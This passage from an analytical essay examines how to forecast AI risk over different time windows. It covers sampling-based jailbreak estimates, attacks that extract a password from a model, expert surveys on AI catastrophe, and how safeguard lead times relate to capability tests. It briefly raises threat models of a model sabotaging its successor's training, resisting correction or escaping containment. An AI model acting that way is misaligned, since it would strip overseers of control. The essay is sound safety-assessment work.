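Repetition also changed which of two models looked safer. Angell and colleagues first took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, choosing the most likely word at every step. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled answers at random instead, Llama did better at smaller numbers of repetitions, but after 10,000 answers per request it had complied at least once with 74% of the requests, compared with 64% for Qwen. A model with a high chance of complying with a few requests does worse at first, but a model with a small chance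 of complying with many can do worse after enough repetitions. The reversal comes from counting whether a harmful answer ever occurred instead of how often, as it did when a longer window reversed the order of two recurring harms.

To predict the worst query among n new ones, Angell and colleagues use

chance that the worst query exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n

where F(τ) is the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is no more than τ. If one query in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance, F(0.1) is 0.999, and 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query. With 5,000 the chance is over 99%.

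They tested the formula on 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 requests 25 times each. They used a random 30% as an evaluation set to estimate F and treated the other 70% as queries from users after release. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would have put rewordings of nearly every request in both. The test shows that the formula works for queries like those already tested, but it provides little evidence about billions of queries on new subjects.

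Rewording a request in ordinary ways, with no attempt to trick the model, often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case the chance rose from 0.02% to 45%. A developer who tests only one wording of each dangerous request could therefore badly misjudge how the model will respond when thousands of people phrase the same request differently.

Very low estimates also depend on how the tester identifies harm. Angell and colleagues used another AI model as the judge, and such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true rate of harm is one in a million, false alarms would outnumber harmful answers by about 100 to one.

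### Training a model to fail predictably

A forecast can also go wrong because the sample contains none of the most dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that appears once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. If the model's responses to other prompts are no guide to how it responds to this kind, no forecaster can use them to predict the result.

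They found such failures with real users' prompts, using ones marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest chance for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This need not contradict the earlier finding that the method usually overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that random variation in a small sample tends to make the forecast too high, while a kind of query missing from the sample, or a tail that bends upwards from the line, makes it too low.

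Their remedy was to train the model so that its highest risks were easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large set representing real use, forecast the highest risks in the large set from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model can also become predictable by getting worse, so they let each task influence the training only in the direction that would lower its risk. When they left out this restriction and kept the same split throughout, the error fell, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

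In the main experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained some. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. Both kinds of training reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, training for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to perform better.

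The improvement on the toxic prompts was smaller. Schwarzer and Niekum used a gentler version of the training that changes the model as little as possible, and it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, making the typical error about 1.8 times smaller. The forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. To train the model, developers would need risk scores for a very large number of tasks, so the method saves effort mainly when they expect to make many forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and only on kinds of tasks they could sample in advance.

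### When the rate per query changes

A measured rate applies to one model. When a developer releases a new version, the old forecast no longer applies, even if the new version is safer on average. An assessor can use today's rate for the months people keep using today's model, but a five-year window will include many models that nobody has tested. Assessors who count in uses still have to forecast how reliable those models will be.

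The users change as well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who had used ChatGPT for six months were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. Most active users now mainly use a language other than English, so a test set of English questions from 2024 would represent them poorly. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much this kind of change can matter. When they tested only the mildest attacks and then forecast the results of the others, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

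Developers can draw new test queries from recent use, but they need data on all the relevant uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. An assessor who relied on it would miss many of the cases where a model can change files or operate other software.

Attackers choose their queries. Suppose that one query in a billion has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer and all the others are safe. With 2.5 billion ordinary queries a day, the model gives 1.25 harmful answers a day on average. If someone finds that query and publishes it, and 10,000 people try it the next day, the model gives about 5,000. The rate per query has risen roughly 4,000-fold, although the model is the same. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers, so their forecast of the worst query is better treated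 as a minimum for a determined attacker. An attacker can also repeat a mediocre query. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 95%.

Failures may also occur together, because many companies use the same model. Suppose failures still average one in a billion queries but come in batches of 1,000, because 1,000 companies give the same agent the same kind of faulty file. The average is still 2.5 failures a day, but the batches typically come 400 days apart. A bank or hospital system that can cope with two or three failures a day may not cope with a thousand at once.

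### From a bad answer to a large harm

All three papers measure what a model outputs or does in a test, while a risk assessment is about damage in the world. The two are related by another probability:

harms per year = queries per year × chance of a harmful answer × chance that the answer leads to harm

Most harmful answers probably cause no damage, because the person is only curious, lacks the means to act or could have found the information elsewhere. If a harmful answer occurs once in a billion queries and one such answer in a thousand leads to serious harm, the return period for serious harm is 400 days at 2.5 billion queries a day. If only one in a million does, the return period is about 1,100 years. None of the papers estimates how likely a harmful answer is to lead to serious harm, and for rare catastrophes this may be more uncertain than how likely the model is to give such an answer.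 The number of harmful answers also doesn't show how severe the worst harm could be, which depends on what people or agents can do with the answers.

For harms caused by agents, assessors could count hours of operation with access to important systems, as aviation engineers count flight hours. A model that manages a power company's network would add a lot to exposure, while one that summarises recipes would add nothing. Developers could measure how often such an agent exceeds its permissions per hour, then use the number of hours they expect it to run to forecast how many times this will happen.

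Counting uses works less well for a permanent loss of control. If the danger arises mainly when developers create a much more capable model, as in Gan's step hazard, exposure is better counted in new models, and doubling queries would not double the risk. Billions of recorded queries would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of the rate.

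## Expert forecasts at different horizons, and the case for short windows

When neither past incidents nor tests can supply a hazard rate, assessors often ask experts for a probability. The answer depends on the period in the question, and two large surveys about AI used very different periods. One covered only the next five years, while the other covered 2030, 2050 and 2100. Readers can compare the forecasts for those three dates to estimate when the forecasters expected the danger to arise.

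### A five-year window for 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The core team, at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

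Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy, so an event could be catastrophic even if nobody died. As on the British risk chart, the top level had no upper limit, so human extinction got the same rating as an event that killed two million people.

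If companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks probably overlap and that they did not ask about the total, so these probabilities can't be combined as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

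Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise. They thought a three-year window would tie experts too closely to current AI systems, while a window of 10 to 15 years would add much more uncertainty "without clearly improving the actionability of the findings". These are sensible reasons to choose five years if a survey covers a single period, but they do not explain why it should cover only one.

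The study ranks risks by their mean severity rating, and the top five are between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 even though their chances of catastrophe differ widely. False information, in fifth place, has a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which is tied for first. The ratings are close because each step up in severity adds only one point, although a catastrophic loss can be a thousand times as large as a severe one. A ranking by expected loss would depend mostly on the chance of catastrophe.

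### What a five-year total leaves open

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe is a total for five years, and the hazard rate could change over that time in many ways that produce the same total. The table shows three of them, giving the chance of catastrophe in each period if none has happened before it.

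| Path of the hazard rate | First year | First two years | Fifth year | Following five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.7% | 9.2% | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| Doubles every year | 0.8% | 2.3% | 11.7% | over 99.9% |
| Halves every year | 11.7% | 17.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

An expert who thinks that defences will soon catch up and one who thinks that the danger is only beginning could both answer 21.5%, yet disagree about almost everything a government needs to decide. A safeguard that takes three years to build would be ready in time for 40% of the five-year cumulative hazard on the constant path, 77% on the doubling path and about 10% on the halving path. Waiting a year would not show which path is right, because a first year without a catastrophe is likely on all three.

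According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. At a constant rate, that is about 2% a year, a hundred times the annual collapse risk that American engineers accept for a single building. If the experts' answers are even roughly right, action is warranted however the risk changes over time.

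### A tournament with three dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular threats, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. They worked in teams from June to October, wrote down the reasons for their forecasts and tried to persuade each other. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

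The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts that Rose Hadshar published with the institute. "Natural causes" are those people did not create, such as asteroids.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
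| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The choice of date reverses the superforecasters' ranking of extinction risks. They thought AI was only a tenth as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2030, and less likely than natural causes. They considered AI the most likely cause by 2050, and by 2100 five times as likely as nuclear weapons and almost 90 times as likely as natural causes. The World Economic Forum's respondents also ranked AI higher over a longer horizon, but they were rating severity, while the superforecasters gave probabilities. The superforecasters were also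 the group less worried about AI.

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030. They still thought it was more likely by 2100, but less than twice as likely.

The smallest figures are too rough to take literally. A median of 0.0001% means the typical superforecaster chose about one in a million, and nobody can tell from experience whether that is more accurate than one in 200,000. But fairly large errors would not undo the reversal. Even if the superforecasters' 2030 figure for AI were five times too low, AI would still rank below nuclear weapons for that date.

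### Did the forecasters expect the danger to rise?

The average hazard rate between two dates follows from the probabilities for each date:

average hazard rate = ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] / years between the dates

AI experts put the probability of catastrophe at 5% by 2050 (P₁) and 12% by 2100 (P₂), so the rate is ln(0.95/0.88)/50, or 0.15% a year. The first period in the table runs from the end of the tournament to the end of 2030, a little over eight years.

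| Event | Forecasters | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |

Both groups expected the danger to rise steeply after 2030. The experts' rate for catastrophe increases almost sixfold and the superforecasters' about thirtyfold. An assessor who took either group's 2030 figure and assumed a constant rate would badly underestimate what the same people expected by 2050. (The medians for different dates can come from different people, so these rates describe the group and not any one member.)

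After 2050 the rate falls slightly in three of the four rows, which can happen even if forecasters didn't expect AI to become safer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI carries a constant 5% annual risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it carries none. This person's average rate is 0.33% a year for the first 20 years and 0.07% for the next 50. The rate falls because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI carries no risk.

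Another possible explanation is that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up, a common error that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Someone who settles on a figure for the first period may adjust it too little for longer ones, answering 50%, 60% and 60% for 5, 10 and 25 years. If some forecasters did this, the tournament's answers for 2100 are too low given what they believed about the earlier dates.

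### Why the two surveys' numbers are so far apart

If the hazard is constant, the Delphi experts' answer for dangerous capabilities implies a rate of 4.8% a year, about 110 times the tournament experts' rate for catastrophe up to 2030. Much of this gap may come from the definitions. The tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of 1 million deaths. With a tail index of 0.5, events 800 times as large are about 28 times rarer. The Delphi study also counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, whereas the tournament counted only deaths.

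Another difference is that the Delphi study reports means and the tournament reports medians. If eight in ten experts answer 5% and the other two answer 90%, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. The Delphi experts had also seen three more years of AI progress, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the Delphi rate is about 4,000 times the superforecasters' rate, far more than a 28-fold adjustment could remove. But an assessor who compared 21.5% and 0.35% as estimates of "AI catastrophe" would see much more disagreement among experts than the surveys support.

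### Do forecasts get worse with distance?

British officials defended short windows partly by arguing that forecasts become less reliable further ahead. The best direct test of this comes from Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which national borders would change. By 2022 they could score all the answers.

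They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Scores were worse at longer horizons. In the fitted trend for people without special knowledge, the error in forecasts about nuclear weapons roughly doubled between 5 and 25 years, and the error in forecasts about borders nearly tripled.

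Part of this increase is automatic, however, because a longer period gives rare events more time to happen. Only one of the 42 nuclear forecasts had come true after five years, so anyone who answered "no" to everything would have scored very well. After 25 years, five had come true. A forecaster who knew these frequencies and gave the same probability for every country would have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. A good score over a short window can therefore reflect little more than the rarity of the events.

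Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists forecasting nuclear weapons beat that benchmark by wide margins at both 10 and 25 years. Specialists on borders did no better than other people, although both groups beat the benchmark overall. Long-range skill therefore seems to depend on the subject, and no one has shown whether it extends to AI catastrophe.

The study is too small to support many further conclusions. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. About 65% of the answers were zero, so the results don't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI changes quickly.

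Greater error at longer horizons is a reason to widen the range around a distant estimate, but not to drop the estimate unless the range becomes so wide that no decision depends on it. In the tournament, the two groups disagreed less, in relative terms, about later dates. The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times theirs for 2100. Closer agreement doesn't make either group right, but it does mean that a shorter window would not have settled their disagreement.

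### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

A better argument for short windows is that they give forecasters feedback. An assessor who makes two-year forecasts can check five sets of them in a decade and learn from the mistakes, while someone who forecasts the year 2100 will probably never find out whether they were right. Old long-range forecasts are of limited help. When Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, looked into their accuracy, it found that many were too imprecise to score.

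People may also be less careful when nobody can prove them wrong. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Four months of discussion hardly changed their views or those of less worried participants. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when they are less likely to be embarrassed. But someone who expects a hazard to grow quickly would also give a modest forecast for 2030 and a high one for 2100, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the participants were careless.

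The organisers tried to get around the delay by rewarding people for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so the advantage may reflect familiarity with each other more than insight into AI.

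Short-range results have not identified the best long-range forecasters. In September 2025 the organisers checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about risk by 2100. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

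Short windows don't solve the feedback problem for rare disasters. Under the earlier rule for records with no events, a decade without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 30% a year. Assessors learn about common harms and technical progress from frequent forecasts, but very little about the rate of the worst harms.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject any use of such estimates in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids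 because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as guesses that differ by orders of magnitude.

They add that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that the first was better would take around a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence more harshly.

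This is a strong objection to treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. A government that spent eight times as much because it trusted the experts' median over the superforecasters' would have no good way to defend the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that public policy needs reasons that people outside the forecasting community can examine.

But a shorter window doesn't answer their objection, because forecasters have no more similar past events to draw on when estimating the chance of extinction from AI in the next two years than when estimating it by 2100. Their imaginary forecaster is a bigger problem for short windows. If the true risk is 0.1% a year, someone who never answers below 1% will overstate the two-year risk at least fivefold but can give the correct 3% for thirty years. Shorter windows also produce smaller probabilities, which are harder to check.

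Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. Choosing such policies is good advice when nobody knows the probability. But rejecting restrictions doesn't follow from the estimates being unreliable, since they could be too low as well as too high. Given this uncertainty, governments should also consider how each policy would turn out if the risk were large.

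### How much of the total can one safeguard remove?

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who calculate the value of preventing extinction often start from the cumulative risk over a very long period. A safeguard adopted today usually reduces the risk for a limited time, but to remove even a small part of that cumulative risk, it would have to keep the risk low in every later period too.

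The tournament experts' figures show how large the mistake can be. The experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A safeguard that halved the hazard rate for the whole period would cut this to 6.2%. If the safeguard worked only until the end of 2030 and later risks stayed the same, it would cut the 12% by 0.15 percentage points. Halving the 12% would overstate the benefit of this shorter-lived safeguard almost fortyfold.

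Thorstad's point is a reason not to credit one safeguard for the whole century, but an assessor can avoid that mistake without shortening the window. As in the calculation above, the assessor needs only the hazard rate for each period and the years in which the safeguard works. A short window can cause the opposite error of giving a safeguard too little credit. If the safeguard took until 2031 to build and then halved the hazard rate for twenty years, an assessment that stopped in 2030 would find no benefit, even though the safeguard would reduce the risk through 2100 by about two percentage points.

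### Forecasters who placed AI milestones too late

The accuracy check also found that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which matters for the choice of window. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Tournament experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI measures, including the olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biosecurity experts in the earlier survey similarly expected AI to gain a dangerous laboratory skill only after 2030, but a model already had it.

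The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The evidence that they expect progress too late is therefore specific to AI, and even there it comes from only four measures, all of test performance.

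Still, a timing error distorts a short-window estimate far more than a long one. Suppose the tournament experts correctly predicted how the hazard rate would change, but expected each change five years too late, so that the higher rate they expected from 2031 began in 2026. The table shows the corrected chances of an AI catastrophe.

| Forecasters | By 2030, original | By 2030, corrected | By 2100, original | By 2100, corrected |
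|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 1.3% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.18% | 2.13% | 2.3% |

The experts' 2030 figure nearly quadruples and the superforecasters' rises 18-fold, while both figures for 2100 barely change. Contrary to the usual argument for short windows, it may be easier to judge whether a growing hazard will arrive at all than whether it will arrive before a particular date.

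Fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence about the size of the risk, since AI won its gold medals without causing a catastrophe. But the superforecasters did link more capable AI to greater danger. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy as much, by 2070. Anyone who accepts that link and now expects such AI sooner should raise their estimate of the risk.

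### Checking a long forecast against nearer events

Of these objections, only the lack of feedback is an argument against long windows in particular, because nobody can wait until 2100 to see whether a probability for that year was right. Errors that grow with distance, weak foundations and exaggerated credit for safeguards are reasons not to rely on a single number, whatever period it covers.

Forecasters can partly make up for this by naming nearer events that would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI worked together to find questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put that chance at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

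This tests the reasoning behind a long-range forecast rather than the person who made it. It doesn't require trusting whoever has the best short-range record, which the tournament gave little reason to do. Someone who expects catastrophe because AI systems will resist correction should lower their estimate of the risk if capable systems reliably accept correction for several years. Repeated escapes should raise the estimate of someone who expects safety because companies will keep such systems contained.

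The method depends on people changing their estimates when the results come in, and Karger and colleagues found little willingness to do so. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a public bet in which rival groups would agree in advance how much each result should shift their views, and a published scorecard would show who kept to the agreement.

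## Choosing horizons for alignment-relevant risks

Assessors who cannot settle on one forecast still have to choose a time horizon. The choice is easier if they start with a decision, such as whether to build a safeguard or release a model, and ask which years that decision will affect. The rules proposed here follow from how hazard rates add up over time. No regulator or company has issued them as advice, though parts already appear in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and in AI companies' safety frameworks. The rules apply both to deliberate misuse and to harms in which AI systems act against people's intentions, because many of the same safeguards protect against both.

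### The safeguard sets the minimum window

A safeguard prevents nothing until it works, and its benefits then last until people replace it or change their minds. An assessment of whether to build it should therefore cover at least

window = lead time + time for which the decision binds

Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and then halves a hazard for five years, so the rule gives a window of eight years. An assessor with a two-year window would find no benefit. An assessor with a five-year window would count only two of the five useful years, which is 40% of the benefit if the hazard is constant. If the hazard doubles every year, the assessor would count only about 10%, because most of the hazard falls in the later years.

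Engineers judge a dam over its whole service life because nobody can rebuild it each time a new assessment comes out. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major failures earlier in the decade, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. A country can rebuild after a dam bursts and apply what it learned, but it would have no such chance after a permanent loss of control over AI.

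How long a decision about AI binds depends on whether people can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within days. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies. An assessment of the decision to publish should therefore cover the period until the model no longer adds to the danger, perhaps because defences have caught up or because better models are freely available.

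Years beyond the minimum matter less, because later decisions can deal with later hazards. Permanent harms are the exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems whose sabotage could plausibly and irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model might do this by manipulating how its successor is trained. The sabotage could take an afternoon and lead to a catastrophe ten years later. An assessor with a two-year window should count the sabotage as the harmful event and include the later catastrophe in its severity.

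### Several windows, with the path between them

Different decisions need different windows, so a published assessment should give figures for two, five and ten years. It should also give a thirty-year figure when the lead time and the binding period together exceed ten years. These lengths are partly a matter of convenience, since British officials already use two and five years, the World Economic Forum uses two and ten, and American law requires thirty.

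The assessment should also give the hazard rate for each year, so that readers can work out the probability over any other window. If the yearly rates are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%, the probability is 0.3% over two years and 3.1% over five. A ministry with a three-year programme can add the first three rates to get 0.7%. When nobody knows how the hazard will change, assessors can publish separate rates for two or three scenarios, such as slow growth, fast growth and growth that stops.

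Most existing models of AI risk are not built to forecast risk over several years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. It explains that a typical model describes one likely attack on one set of defences, while real attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. The modelled attack may therefore not represent even a single year's risk, "let alone a multi-year forecast".

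Modellers can let inputs change over time, but the number of inputs then grows quickly, and many of them depend on each other. A model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs form 45. If each of five inputs gets its own value for each of five years, there are 25 inputs and 300 pairs. Modellers could avoid most of this growth by letting only one or two inputs, such as the number of attackers, change over time and rebuilding the rest of the model when the evidence changes.

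### The same thresholds for every harm

A ranking is fair only if "catastrophe" means the same thing for each harm, and in AI policy it rarely does. Jackson and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. With a tail index of 0.5, events that kill at least five million people are about 300 times rarer than events that kill at least 50. An assessor who used California's threshold for cyberattacks and Chin's for loss of control would therefore overstate the relative likelihood of cyberattacks by a factor of about 300.

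The probability also needs a stated period. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) suggest sorting AI systems by the chance of a given harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but they do not say over what period. If the 1% is an annual chance, it compounds to 4.9% over five years, so the same system could fall into either category depending on the period.

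Assessors who compare levels of harm, as flood engineers do, should use the same return period for each. A loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded is a 200-year event if the horizon is two years but a 1,000-year event if it is ten, so the ten-year figure is larger even when the hazard has not grown.

### Hazards at a given level of capability

An assessor can be right about how dangerous a capability is and wrong about when it will arrive. Stating the two separately keeps an error in the date from spoiling the whole estimate. If a new capability raises the hazard rate from one level to another, then

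cumulative hazard = (old rate × years before it arrives) + (new rate × years after)

Suppose the rate is 0.1% a year now and will be 2% a year once AI systems reach a certain level. The table shows the window probability for three arrival dates.

| The capability arrives after | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1% | 7.8% | 16.6% |
| 4 years | 0.2% | 2.4% | 11.7% |
| 8 years | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

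If progress speeds up and the capability arrives after one year instead of four, the two-year probability rises tenfold, while the ten-year probability rises by less than 50%. The assessor only has to change the arrival date and can leave both hazard rates as they were.

The EU's voluntary code already covers most of what this requires. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories that develop the most advanced models define risk tiers by capability, including at least one that their model has not reached. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions.

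The measure also requires developers to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, but not to estimate how long those safeguards would take to build. Adding that estimate would make the forecasts much more useful. For example, if a developer expects to reach the next tier in 12 to 24 months and the safeguards take 18 months to build, work on them should start now.

The hazard also depends on use and defences, both of which may have changed if a capability arrives three years late. Assessors should therefore state their assumptions about both for each level. For step hazards, they should also give a probability per new model.

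### How much warning can a capability test give?

The leading developers tie their safeguards to capabilities, not dates. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that pass certain thresholds until it has built safeguards against severe harm. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies capability levels at which models could pose severe risks without further safeguards.

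A company needs to know when a risk will arrive unless it can always hold back a model until the safeguards are ready. Some safeguards, such as laws and vaccine factories, are outside its control, and its competitors may not wait for them. Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry but states that it cannot commit to following all of them alone. A model can also cause harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it.

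Developers therefore need a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind planned early-warning tests with a "safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of testing. The buffer also has to cover the lead time of the safeguard. If capability grows exponentially, the warning should come at

warning level = dangerous level ÷ 2^[(time between tests + lead time)/doubling time]

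Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours. Suppose also that developers test every three months, the safeguard takes six months to build, and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated. The warning must then come when models can complete 24-hour tasks. If progress were twice as fast, the warning would have to come at about 5.6 hours.

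If the safeguard takes three years to build, the warning must come when models can complete tasks of only 11 minutes. Testers could learn very little from such a model about what a model that can complete tasks 530 times longer would do. The exact numbers depend on task length being a good measure of danger, which is doubtful, but a better measure would not remove the problem. Assessors need a long-range forecast, however uncertain, for safeguards that take years to build.

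OpenAI's experience with biology shows how short the warning can be. In April 2025, its o3 model matched expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems. In June, as its models approached the company's "high" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests. This timing suggests that the company had at most a few months to prepare, which is enough time to improve a filter but not to change the law. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was late, because the virology test is not the company's own threshold.

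The European Commission's code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after an assessment, tests that miss what a model can do, and safeguards that fail. Developers choose the size of the margin and could use the formula above to calculate the allowance for capability improvements. The code also requires action if risks will foreseeably "soon" become unacceptable, but it does not define "soon" in months. A sensible reading is that "soon" means within the time needed to put the necessary safeguards in place.

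### How often to reassess

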